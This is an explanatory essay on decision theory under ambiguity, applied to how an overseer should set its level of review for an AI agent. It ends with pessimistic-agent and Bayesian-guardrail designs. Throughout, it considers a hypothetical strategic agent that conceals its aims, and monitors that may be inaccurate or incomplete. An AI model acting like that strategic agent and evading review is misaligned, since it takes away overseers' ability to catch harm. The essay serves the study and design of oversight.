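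Harsanyi argued that maximin makes a decision depend entirely on an unlikely event, no matter how little probability the chooser gives it. In his view, the chooser in effect assigns the worst case a probability of one or nearly one, and is responsible for that number even if they don't state it. In the review example, any probability of the worst case above about 66% would justify full review, but the minimax overseer would choose full review even at one in a million.

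Evidence may therefore make no difference to the decision. Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" for this reason, and Manski notes that a maximin planner choosing between two treatments can ignore a clinical trial whatever its results. Suppose an error-prone agent makes a clumsy mistake in half of all weeks, and a strategic agent makes one in one week out of a hundred. An overseer could use targeted review if it sees such a mistake and full review otherwise. Compared with always using full review, this plan would cut the expected loss from 26 to 17 if the agent is error-prone, but raise it from 30 to 30.1 if the agent is strategic. A minimax overseer would reject the plan because it raises the worst-case expected loss by 0.1.

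Rawls answered in 1974 that maximin was for large questions about the structure of society, not small ones such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi found this reply inept because his own examples can be restated for a whole country, with hundreds of thousands of patients instead of two, and he seems right about that. He accepted that maximin could be a convenient approximation in some applied work, such as studying tax rates.

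A better reply is that the flight is the wrong kind of example. Defenders of maximin recommend it under Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, but airlines' crash records let us estimate the probability of a crash. A crash is also an accident rather than an adversary's choice.

Harsanyi's translation into probabilities can also fail. Anderson and Zachary give a case in which the minimax choice has losses of 4, 3 and 3 in three scenarios, while the two alternatives have losses of 0, 5, 2 and 5, 0, 0. Whatever probabilities the chooser assigns to the scenarios, one of the alternatives has a lower expected loss than the minimax choice. But the case gives little support to minimax, because a coin toss between the alternatives has expected losses of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, which are lower than the minimax choice's losses in every scenario.

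How strongly Harsanyi's objection applies depends on how little the overseer knows. It applies in full if every probability consistent with the overseer's evidence is low enough to favour light review, even though the evidence doesn't justify any single number. The objection is much weaker if the overseer can't rule out a probability of 50%.

### Sunstein's conditions

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) asks when a government regulator should try to eliminate the worst case, including possibly for artificial intelligence. Sunstein starts from Rawls, who thought maximin made sense only when three conditions held together: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above what maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions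 to defend strong precautions against climate change, adding that the threats must be realistic.

One objection is that the conditions make the rule trivial, because people should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if doing so requires almost no sacrifice. Sunstein largely accepts this and thinks the hard cases are those where precautions require a large sacrifice. Eliminating the worst case may impose serious burdens, give up very large benefits or create new risks that are just as uncertain. A society that spent heavily on each of twenty catastrophes of unknown probability might have nothing left for hazards that are very bad but not catastrophic, and 90% likely.

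Economists also object that only someone infinitely averse to risk would use maximin. Sunstein replies that this assumes the chooser can assign probabilities, which is impossible under Knightian uncertainty. But Sunstein concedes that the objection can work when the probability is known to lie in a low range, and that regulators seldom face uncertainty with no bounds.

Sunstein recommends roughly weighing gains against losses without using probabilities. Maximin is most attractive when it makes the worst case much better, when the options have similar potential gains, and when following it does not mean very large losses. In the review example, moving from light to targeted review improves the worst case by 60 units and loses 5 if the agent is aligned, which is a good case for precaution. Moving from targeted to full review improves the worst case by only 10 more units and loses another 20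 if the agent is aligned. Sunstein's conditions therefore support targeted review, as minimax regret does, rather than full review, which is the minimax choice.

This weighing is sensible, but it still requires some information about probabilities, because whether 10 units of protection are worth 20 units of cost depends on how often the overseer would need the protection. Sunstein admits that no simple rule works in the hardest cases, but he still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the possible catastrophe is genuine and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

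### Who draws up the list

Both minimax rules need a finite list of states, or at least a limit on how bad the states can get. Manski describes this as a list of "known unknowns", because decision theory assumes that the chooser does not consider possibilities outside it. Full review guarantees a loss of at most 30 only against the three agents in the table.

The choice of defence also depends on which threats the overseer lists. With the strategic agent on the list, minimax loss favours full review. If the overseer removes that agent as too far-fetched, the largest losses become 20, 8 and 26, and minimax loss favours targeted review. To apply Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic, the overseer must therefore judge once whether each threat is probable enough to list. An overseer that thinks a strategic agent barely realistic enough to list chooses the same defence as one that is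 nearly certain it has one.

Even when a planner considers many scenarios, only a few may determine the minimax choice. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner sets *n* quantities on a continuous scale, and the costs are suitably well behaved, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine that choice. An overseer that sets only one number, such as the share of outputs that people read, might consider fifty scenarios and make a choice that depends on just two. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities often do so only by making a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. They suggest agreeing on some core scenarios and attaching more extreme ones to each, which brings back a limited use of probability because each extreme scenario is understood to be less likely than its core.

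Manski would have society decide what counts as a loss and researchers decide which states are possible. For an AI system, the researchers who know most about what it can do will often work for its developer, which also pays for the review. In the example, leaving the strategic agent off the list of possible states saves the developer 20 units whenever the agent turns out to be aligned. An outside evaluator would not have that incentive but would need enough access to the system to know which threats belong on the list.

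## Preparing for a range of probabilities

Minimax uses no probabilities, while a strict Bayesian needs one for every state. Many overseers can narrow the probabilities to a range but not to exact values. An overseer might be confident that the chance of a strategic agent is well under 50% but have no good reason to choose 1% over 10%. A robust Bayesian overseer keeps every prior it finds reasonable and judges each option by the prior least favorable to that option.

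Suppose the overseer thinks the probability of a strategic agent could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, with aligned agents still ten times as common as error-prone ones. All three levels of review do worst at 10%, where the expected losses are 11.6 for light review, 8.7 for targeted and 25.6 for full. The overseer therefore chooses targeted review, which has the lowest of these losses. A strict Bayesian who settled on 1% would choose light review, and a minimax overseer would choose full review.

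### Maxmin expected utility

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave this rule its standard form, and a journal published their paper in 1989. Let *f* be an option, *f*(*s*) its result in state *s*, *u* the value (or utility) that the chooser puts on each result, and *C* the set of priors. The value of the option is

*V*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of the sum over *s* of *P*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)),

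and the chooser picks the option with the highest value. For losses, this means picking the option whose largest expected loss across the set is smallest. If *C* contains a single prior, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If *C* contains every possible prior, including those that are certain of one state, it is minimax loss.

The rule accounts for the usual choices in Ellsberg's three-colour urn, where only the share of red balls is known. Let *C* contain every prior that gives red a probability of 1/3 and black anything from 0 to 2/3:

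| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Expected winnings across the set | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | $33 | $33 |
| II | black | $0 to $67 | $0 |
| III | red or yellow | $33 to $100 | $33 |
| IV | black or yellow | $67 | $67 |

Someone who looks only at the last column chooses I over II and IV over III, as most people do. A narrower set of probabilities can lead to the same choices. For example, if black has a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, the worst case is $17 for bet II and $50 for bet III.

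Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if they were using the formula with some set *C*. They did not assume that people have sets of priors in their heads. Most of the axioms also appear in expected utility theory, but the independence axiom, a close relative of Savage's sure-thing principle, does not carry over. If you prefer *f* to *g*, independence requires you to prefer a lottery between *f* and any third option *h* to the same lottery between *g* and *h*. Gilboa and Schmeidler replaced it with two weaker conditions.

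Certainty-independence keeps the requirement only when *h* has the same result in every state. If you prefer bet A to bet B, you should still prefer A when a coin toss decides whether you get your chosen bet or a sure $20. Gilboa and Schmeidler thought people could picture mixing a bet with a sure thing more easily than mixing it with another gamble, and so would be less likely to reverse their preference.

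Under uncertainty aversion, if you are indifferent between two options, a lottery between them must be at least as good as either. Raiffa's coin toss to decide whether to bet on green or yellow is such a lottery, and it works as a hedge. If the mix of colours is completely unknown, the formula values a $100 bet on either colour at $0, its value under the worst prior, but values the coin toss at $50. Full independence would not allow the toss to be worth more than either bet.

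Uncertainty aversion describes a cautious person, and someone who enjoyed unknown odds would violate it without contradicting themselves. The theorem therefore shows what a certain kind of caution amounts to, but not that an overseer should be cautious or how large *C* should be.

### Leaving a share of probability open

A simple way to build the set is contamination. The overseer keeps a base prior *P*₀ but leaves open a share ε of the probability, which could belong anywhere. The set then contains every prior of the form

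*P* = (1 − ε) × *P*₀ + ε × *Q*,

where *Q* can be any prior at all. The worst *Q* for an option puts all its probability on the state where that option loses most, so the largest expected loss is

(1 − ε) × (expected loss under *P*₀) + ε × (largest loss).

In the review example, with the base prior of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, this comes to 2.8 + 97.2ε for light review, 5.62 + 34.38ε for targeted review and 25.14 + 4.86ε for full review.

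| ε | Light review | Targeted review | Full review | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 25.1 | Light |
| 2% | 4.7 | 6.3 | 25.2 | Light |
| 10% | 12.5 | 9.1 | 25.6 | Targeted |
| 50% | 51.4 | 22.8 | 27.6 | Targeted |
| 80% | 80.6 | 33.1 | 29.0 | Full |
| 100% | 100 | 40 | 30 | Full |

ε sets how pessimistic the overseer is, from 0 for a strict Bayesian to 100% for a minimax overseer. The choice changes from light to targeted review at an ε of about 4.5%, and from targeted to full review at about 66%.

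A strict Bayesian could object that the overseer has only raised its estimate of the chance of a strategic agent. That is true in this table, because each of the three levels of review has its largest loss when the agent is strategic. The overseer therefore acts exactly like someone with a single prior that gives a strategic agent a probability of 0.01 + 0.99ε. The two switching points correspond to probabilities of about 5.4% and 66%, which are also the thresholds for a strict Bayesian.

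The two stances lead to different choices when the options have different worst states. The earlier option of suspending the agent loses 60 units if the agent is aligned or error-prone and 5 if it is strategic. A strict Bayesian who thought the agent 80% likely to be strategic would suspend it, for an expected loss of 16 against 29 under full review. A robust Bayesian with ε at 80% would choose full review, because suspension does worst when the open share falls on the harmless states, which gives a loss of about 60. An overseer that is very unsure of its prior therefore avoids drastic measures that would be a serious mistake if the agent turned out to be fine, unlike one that is fairly sure it faces an enemy.

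Contamination also shares a weakness with minimax. If we add the disaster that review can do almost nothing about, with losses of 500, 510 and 505 for light, targeted and full review, the worst *Q* always puts all its probability on that disaster. The overseer then chooses light review at every value of ε. Unlike the minimax overseer, the robust Bayesian can fix this by limiting how much of the open share can go to each state. If the disaster's probability is capped at 0.1%, it adds about half a unit to each option's loss and hardly affects the comparison.

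### Giving the worst prior less weight

Judging an option only by its worst prior can seem too severe, even when the set of priors is reasonable. The α-maxmin rule also takes the best prior into account. It multiplies the option's largest expected loss by α and its smallest by 1 − α, then adds them. Here α measures how much the chooser dislikes the uncertainty that the set describes. When α is 1, the rule is the same as Gilboa and Schmeidler's, and when α is 0, only the best prior counts.

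With ε at 10%, expected losses in the review example range from 2.5 to 12.5 for light review and from 5.6 to 9.1 for targeted review. An overseer prefers light review if α is below about 0.47. Someone who saw only this choice could not tell whether the overseer had a narrow range of priors or a wide range and a low α.

Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, apply α-maxmin to public safety. A planner might, for example, have enough money to make only two of three buildings safe from an earthquake. If the planner spends it all on two buildings, the third will collapse. If the planner divides it equally, each building has a one-in-three chance of collapsing, but the number that collapse depends on whether they tend to fall together, which nobody knows. Either way, one building collapses on average. Blanchet and colleagues show that planners who prefer the equal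 division also like either ambiguity or risk, so a planner who wants both fairness and a predictable total has to give up some of one.

The smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, uses every prior in the set. The chooser weights each prior by how likely it is to be right and calculates the expected loss under each. A function φ then transforms these losses so that large ones count more than proportionally, and the chooser takes the weighted average of the results. The weights represent the chooser's beliefs, and the curvature of φ represents aversion to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the model reduces to a strict Bayesian's average. As φ curves more sharply, the choice approaches that of the maxmin rule.

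If the overseer thinks the two colleagues who put the chance of a strategic agent at 1% and 10% are equally likely to be right, the average expected losses are almost tied, at 7.22 for light review and 7.18 for targeted review. If φ squares each expected loss before averaging, light review becomes as bad as an expected loss known to be 8.5, and targeted review as bad as one known to be 7.4. The overseer then clearly prefers targeted review, because it has the lower expected loss if the more worried colleague is right.

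This model handles extreme opinions better than maxmin, because an overseer can give a far-fetched prior a small weight instead of including it fully or leaving it out. But the weights are also probabilities, and an overseer that could not justify a probability for the strategic agent may find it just as hard to justify a probability that a colleague's estimate is correct.

### Where the range comes from

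Disagreement among experts is the most obvious source of a range. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) treats a set of priors as a group of experts with one prior each. This lets other people check who was asked and what they answered. However, the maxmin rule makes the choice depend heavily on whoever is most worried. If the overseer's colleagues all give figures between 1% and 10% and one more person says 70%, the overseer moves from targeted to full review. So it needs a rule for who counts as an expert before it hears the answers. Agreement can also mislead, because experts who rely on the same tests will share any mistakes in them.

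An evaluation team could also base ε on its past errors. Suppose it has rated a hundred earlier systems, and three of the ratings turned out to be badly wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the true error rate then runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Setting ε at the observed 3% would lead to light review, but the interval includes rates above the switching point of 4.5%. The count would also miss any system that successfully hid a problem. On the other hand, contamination treats every error as if it could conceal the worst state, and many wrong ratings would be less harmful than that.

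The hardest doubt to quantify is that the overseer's whole way of reasoning about the agent might be mistaken, which statisticians call misspecification. For example, the overseer's base prior might assume that agents behave in use as they did in tests. If so, a thousand more tests would make the estimate more precise without making that assumption any more likely to be true.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that the most advanced AI raises a deeper problem than Knightian uncertainty, because analysts can't even list all the harms whose probabilities they would need to estimate. They propose that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do. The paper cites an American programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from an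 imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because a detailed story gives underwriters specific steps to doubt.

The evidence for the proposal is a mathematical model rather than a trial. Underwriters would also have no claims records for strategic AI agents, so their figures could be as uncertain as anyone else's. But the process would at least produce a written list of states and a reason for each number, which is more than most overseers have when they choose a prior.

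Critics can still object that ε only hides an arbitrary choice, because an overseer that cannot defend 1% as the chance of a strategic agent now has to defend 10% as the share it leaves open. The number is arbitrary, but that matters less for the decision. In the review example, any ε from 5% to 65% leads to targeted review, so two people who disagree widely about ε can still agree on what to do. Near 4.5%, a small difference in ε changes the choice, and the overseer should admit that it is relying on a judgement it cannot fully support.

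Strict Bayesians face a version of the same charge. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), who criticize models with sets of priors, accept in *Rejoinder*, a reply to commentators, that Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable. A single prior also has to be chosen somehow, and stating it to two decimal places may make it look better founded than it is.

### Evidence that widens the range

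The usual way to learn with a set of priors is to update each one by Bayes' rule and keep the resulting set of posteriors. An overseer that does this can respond to evidence that a minimax overseer would ignore, such as the clumsy mistake that left the minimax overseer at full review. With ε at 70%, it also starts with full review. After it sees such a mistake, the highest probability in its set that the agent is strategic falls from about 70% to 30%, and it moves to targeted review. It would stay at full review after the mistake only if ε were above about 91%.

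But evidence can also widen a set of probabilities, whatever the evidence turns out to be. Statisticians call this dilation. Suppose you toss a fair coin and, separately, a coin whose chance of heads is some unknown number *b* between 0 and 1, and you see neither result. The probability that the fair coin landed heads is exactly 1/2. Now someone truthfully tells you that the two coins match.

The chance that both coins landed heads is *b*/2, and the chance that both landed tails is (1 − *b*)/2, so the chance of a match is 1/2 for every *b*. Given a match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is (*b*/2) ÷ (1/2) = *b*. Since *b* could be anything from 0 to 1, your probability for the fair coin has spread from exactly 1/2 to that whole interval. If you had heard that the coins did not match, the probability would be 1 − *b*, which covers the same interval. You could have known before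 asking that either answer would spread your probability this way.

Suppose you are a maxmin chooser and can pay $40 for a bet that wins $100 if the fair coin landed heads. Before you hear whether the coins match, the bet is worth $50, so you buy it. After you hear either answer, it is worth $0 under the worst prior, so you refuse it. If you foresee this, you should be willing to pay almost $10 not to hear the answer.

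An overseer could run into the same problem with an untested monitor. Suppose reviewers have checked many outputs of a certain kind and found that half are harmful. A new monitor flags some of these outputs, and it is right with an unknown probability *a*, which is the same for harmful and harmless outputs. The chance that an output is harmful is then *a* if the monitor flags it and 1 − *a* if it doesn't. If the overseer can't rule out any value of *a*, switching the monitor on replaces its well-measured 50% with a range from 0% to 100%.

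The widening is easier to accept than it first appears, because once you know that the coins match, a question about the fair coin is also a question about the other coin, about which you knew nothing. A strict Bayesian who considered all values of *b* equally likely would still say 1/2, but this answer would no longer rest on the coin's known fairness. The problems come from combining the wider range with a rule that acts on the worst probability in it, and from being unable to ignore the evidence.

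The overseer can prevent the problem in the monitor example by measuring the monitor's accuracy first. If tests show that it is right at least 80% of the time, a flag raises the chance of harm to between 80% and 100%, and no flag lowers it to between 0% and 20%. But Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) note in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that anyone who accepts that fair coins exist can rule out dilation in every case only by giving up all but trivial sets of priors.

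### Plans that fall apart

A maxmin chooser may also abandon its plan as soon as it learns something it had fully expected to learn. In Ellsberg's urn example, you prefer bet IV, which pays on black or yellow, to bet III, which pays on red or yellow. After the draw, someone tells you that the ball is not yellow.

Updating each prior gives red a probability between 1/3 and 1 and black a probability between 0 and 2/3. Bet III now pays only on red and is worth $33 at worst, while Bet IV pays only on black and is worth $0 at worst, so you now prefer III. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have paid and you would have been indifferent between them. You preferred IV before you heard anything, even though nothing you could have heard would have made you prefer it. Decision theorists call carrying out the plan you judged best at the start dynamic consistency, and your preferences here violate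 it.

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein 2008; final version 2009) uses such cases to argue that Ellsberg's choices are a mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein borrow a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler themselves: a choice is rational if the chooser doesn't regret it after someone explains what it involves. They think anyone who made Ellsberg's choices would be embarrassed to see where they lead.

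They can lead you to waste money. Suppose a dealer offers you bet III for nothing or bet IV for $1, and lets you exchange IV for III after you hear whether the ball is yellow. If you don't foresee your change of mind, you pay the dollar, because IV looks $34 better. If the ball is not yellow, you exchange IV for III. Whatever the colour, you end up $1 worse off than if you had taken III at the start.

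If you do foresee the change, you can protect yourself by refusing to learn whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this just as bad, because a statistician would struggle to justify refusing to look at free data. Refusing information is also odd for someone who became cautious because they lacked it.

You could instead make yourself stick to the plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that this makes your choices depend on money you have already spent. Suppose you will bet on red or black if you learn that the ball is not yellow. Before that, you can pay a fee to receive $100 if the ball is yellow. If the fee is $30, your best plan is to pay it and later bet on black, which is worth $37 at worst. If the fee is $40, your best plan is to keep the money and bet on red, which is worth $33. When you bet, the colours and their odds are the same in both cases, and the only difference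 is whether you paid a fee that no longer matters.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why people might make Ellsberg's choices by mistake. In ordinary life, someone who offers you a used car or a bet on a horse often knows more than you do and may be able to change the odds. Being wary of such offers makes sense, and people may carry the habit into experiments where nobody can tamper with the urn. On this account, caution about unknown odds is right only when an informed opponent can influence them.

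In oversight, this explanation supports the robust Bayesian more than it undermines them. A strategic agent knows its own aims better than the overseer does, so it is the kind of informed opponent that Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people should be wary of. Their argument is stronger against using a wide range of probabilities for an error-prone agent's mistakes, because nobody is manipulating those mistakes and the overseer can count them.

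These reversals don't arise in the review example if the overseer chooses only among the three levels of review. The strategic agent is the worst case for all three levels, both before and after the evidence, so the overseer uses the same prior for the plan and the later choice. The two can conflict once the overseer adds an option with a different worst case, such as suspension.

### Narrowing the choice or fixing the plan

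In *Two out of three ain't bad*, the economist Siniscalchi replies that the critics are treating a trade-off as a defect. No theory of choice under ambiguity can fully achieve three things at once: allow every attitude to ambiguity, make later choices depend only on what is still possible, and guarantee that people carry out their plans. Siniscalchi would give up the guarantee and have people foresee their own changes of mind.

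On this view, someone who refuses to hear whether the ball is yellow is giving up information to keep control over their later choice, much as a smoker throws away cigarettes. They don't dislike information itself. If they could bind themselves to a plan, free information would never hurt them, because they could plan to ignore it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected the comparison with smokers, arguing that a craving is a fact about the body, while a set of priors is a tool for thinking that people can replace if it works badly. Siniscalchi answers that if people have thought the matter over and kept their preferences, theorists have no grounds to overrule them.

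Siniscalchi's answer is reasonable for describing people but less so for advising an overseer. An overseer chooses its decision rule and has to explain the results to others. It would be giving a poor explanation if it said it declined to run a test because it would have reacted badly to the result, when a better rule was available.

Other replies keep dynamic consistency but give up something else, such as the freedom to use any set of priors. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, show that a maxmin chooser who updates each prior by Bayes' rule is dynamically consistent only if the set of priors is "rectangular", meaning that it contains every combination of one prior's probabilities for what the chooser will learn next with another prior's probabilities for what follows. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the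 Smooth Ambiguity Model*, found that the smooth ambiguity model needs a similar condition.

Ellsberg's urn shows how much this can require. Suppose the initial priors give red a probability of 1/3 and black a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. The probability of "not yellow" is then between 1/2 and 5/6, and the probability of red given "not yellow" is between 2/5 and 2/3. If any value in one range can be paired with any value in the other, the probability of red ranges from 20% to 56%, although everyone knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. Bet IV's chance of winning was exactly 2/3 under the initial priors, but its worst case is now 44%, compared with 50% for bet III. The chooser is now consistent, but only because it prefers III from the start, whereas most people choose IV.

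Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this and conclude that consistency may be the wrong demand in some settings. They think consistency suits problems that people naturally describe one step at a time. For instance, an overseer might believe that the chance of a serious failure in the coming month lies in an interval that depends on what has happened so far. Setting such an interval for every month and every history produces a rectangular set. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't work only for some kinds of news, and that there is nothing strange about learning that a ball is not yellow.

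Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep Ellsberg's choices and change the updating instead. In their approach, a person first finds the best plan and then updates only the priors that will not overturn it. Suppose the probability of black is between 1/4 and 5/12. After "not yellow", updating every prior would put the probability of red between 44% and 57%. Someone who had planned to bet on red, with no payoff on yellow, keeps only the part of this range at or above 50%, while someone who had chosen bet IV keeps only the part at or below 50%. Two people with the same priors and the same news therefore end up with different beliefs about the ball.

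Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this a distortion of belief, and Siniscalchi, who generally defends ambiguity models, also has misgivings about it. If an evaluator's range for the chance that a model is strategic depended on which safeguards the company had already paid for, nobody should trust that range as an estimate. The method makes more sense as a record of a decision already made, because the plan determines what the chooser does and the trimmed set of priors only makes that plan look like the best response to the news.

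An overseer can get the same consistency more openly by choosing a whole plan in advance. Before running a test, it lists the possible results, considers plans that specify a response to each, and calculates each plan's largest expected loss over its original set of priors. It then carries out the plan for which that loss is smallest. It can update its beliefs honestly because its posteriors no longer determine what it does. Fixing responses in advance may also help against an adversary that tries to manipulate what the overseer learns, but consistency is a reason to do it even without an adversary.

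Repetition strengthens the case for planning. Suppose you play Ellsberg's game a thousand times with the same urn, putting the ball back after each draw. If you always keep bet IV, you will win about two-thirds of the time whatever the urn contains. If you exchange it for bet III whenever the ball is not yellow, you might win every time, but you might also win only a third of the time. Each exchange looks cautious when you make it, but together they halve your worst-case win rate. An overseer whose policy covers thousands of tasks is usually in this position, so it should judge whether the policy as a whole is cautious, rather than each choice separately.

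Planning ahead takes more work, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out. A strict Bayesian needs to work out what to do only for the result that occurs, while someone who plans ahead has to consider every possible result, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each further test. The overseer may also see something nobody anticipated. The plan won't cover it, so the overseer has to update its priors instead and accept that it may not do what it would have chosen beforehand.

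## AI designs that act on the most cautious plausible theory

A robust Bayesian overseer needs a range of probabilities, and expert disagreement and past errors may both fail to supply a convincing one. Some researchers have proposed getting the range from the evidence itself. The system starts with a single prior over theories of how the world works, updates it by Bayes' rule, discards the theories that have become too improbable, and acts as if the most alarming remaining theory were true. An AI agent could apply this rule to its own actions, or a separate program could apply it to the actions an agent proposes.

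### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that learns from reward, a number between 0 and 1 that it receives after each action. The agent doesn't know how its surroundings work. It has a list of world-models, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history, and it keeps a posterior over them. It also has a mentor, such as a human, who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step:

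1. The agent ranks the world-models by posterior probability and keeps them, from the top down, until together they hold more than a share β of the probability.
2. For each plan it could follow, it calculates the expected reward under every model it kept and notes the lowest figure.
3. It finds the plan whose lowest figure is highest. That figure is its pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's behaviour at random from its posteriors, and calculates the reward the mentor could expect if both were right. If this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own plan.

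If *V*(*π*, *ν*) is the expected reward from plan *π* under world-model *ν*, the pessimistic value is

max over *π* of min over *ν* of *V*(*π*, *ν*),

where *ν* runs over the models the agent kept.

An overseer could use the same rule in the review example by treating the three kinds of agent as three world-models, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. With β at 0.85, it keeps only "aligned" and chooses light review. With β at 0.95, it also keeps "error-prone" and chooses targeted review, the minimax choice when no strategic agent is on the list. With β at 0.99 or more, it keeps all three and chooses full review, as a minimax overseer would. But it can still learn from evidence. After the clumsy mistake, the probability of a strategic agent falls to about 0.2%, so an overseer with β at 0.995 drops that model and moves to targeted review. The rule's weakness is that a model's probability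 no longer affects the choice once the model is in the set. At β = 0.99, a 1% chance of a strategic agent leads to the same choice as certainty would.

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result is about events that have never happened. Let *E* be any event that a program could recognise from the agent's history within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time by an action of its own is at least

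1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the prior probability of the true world-model. To see what *c* is, imagine a double of the true model that makes the same predictions until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The number *c* is the prior probability of the double divided by that of the truth.

Before *E* happens, no evidence can distinguish the double from the truth, so as long as the truth keeps a reasonable share of the posterior, the double does too. If β is large enough, the agent keeps the double in its set. Any plan that causes *E* at once then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either picks another plan or asks the mentor. The result is attractive mainly because the designers don't have to describe *E* or even think of it.

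This can require a β very close to 1. If the truth has a prior of 1% and the double is a tenth as probable, a 95% guarantee requires a β of at least 0.99995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the agent starts out assigning the truth a higher probability. If that raised the truth's probability to 50%, with the double still a tenth as probable, a β of 0.9975 would be enough.

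The guarantee also covers welcome events, such as a useful discovery that nobody has made before. The discovery has a double too, so an agent with β this high may leave it to the mentor. The agent can still do better than the mentor at familiar things. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 1/2. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, however close β is to 1.

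Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the chance that it asks the mentor falls towards zero. They give no time bound for either result. In a fully general environment, a single early mistake can do permanent damage, so no one can guarantee a limit on the agent's total regret.

The agent is so general that nobody can run it. Its list of world-models has to be enormous to be likely to contain the true one, and no computer can calculate the posterior over a list that large. Cohen and Hutter accept that their agent is tractable only with a very simple list, and offer it as something for practical designs to approximate.

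### A guardrail based on the most alarming plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) puts the cautious calculation in a guardrail that is separate from the agent. When the agent proposes an action, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold. Developers can specify any event as the harm, and each theory on the guardrail's list gives a probability for that event.

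The obvious estimate is the average over all the theories, weighted by their posteriors. This can be far too low if the true theory has little weight and predicts much more harm than the others. Taking the highest figure from any theory would be safe, but some far-fetched theory will predict disaster from almost anything. Bengio and colleagues therefore take the highest figure from the plausible theories. They rank the theories by posterior and count a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. (This α has nothing to do with the α-maxmin rule.)

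Here is an example with three theories:

| Theory | Posterior | Combined posterior so far | Share of the combined posterior | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The average chance of harm is about 0.029. With α at 0.1, only A and B are plausible, so the bound is 0.02. The bound can therefore be less cautious than the average, which still gives some weight to C. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.025 would block this action if it used the average but allow it if it used this bound. With α at 0.04, C is plausible too, and the bound rises to 0.5.

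The guarantee needs a much smaller α. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the plausible set at every step, and the bound is never below the true chance of harm. The proof works because the truth generates the evidence. Bad luck can make the truth look improbable for a while, but the chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

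If the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005. In the example, an α of 0.04 would give a 95% guarantee only if the true theory had a prior above 80%, and an α of 0.1 could not give that guarantee for any prior. At α = 0.0005, the plausible set can contain as many as 2,000 theories, and a single alarming one is enough to block an action.

A simpler version of the bound applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the chance of harm under that theory, and uses the theory with the highest product. In the example the products are 0.0008, 0.003 and 0.025, so it uses C and reports the chance of harm under C, which is 0.5. After enough observations this figure is never too low, but the theorem doesn't say how many are enough. The observations also aren't independent if an agent changes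 its behaviour as it learns.

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit, a simple problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" and gets a random reward from the one it picks. This bandit had ten arms, each with ten features that were either present or absent. A hidden list determined which features counted, and an arm's average reward was the number of counted features it had. If a single reward exceeded a certain level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

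With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action even when the threshold was lenient, so there were few deaths and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. The extra risk brought more reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 0.1 many episodes ended too early for the agent to benefit. Intermediate values of α gave results more like those of the plain average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

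For comparison, Bengio and colleagues included a guardrail that was given the true theory. Even with this guardrail, many agents died when the threshold was 0.1, because a risk limit that is reasonable for one action can be much too high for a long task. A 10% risk at each of 25 steps adds up to a 93% risk over the episode.

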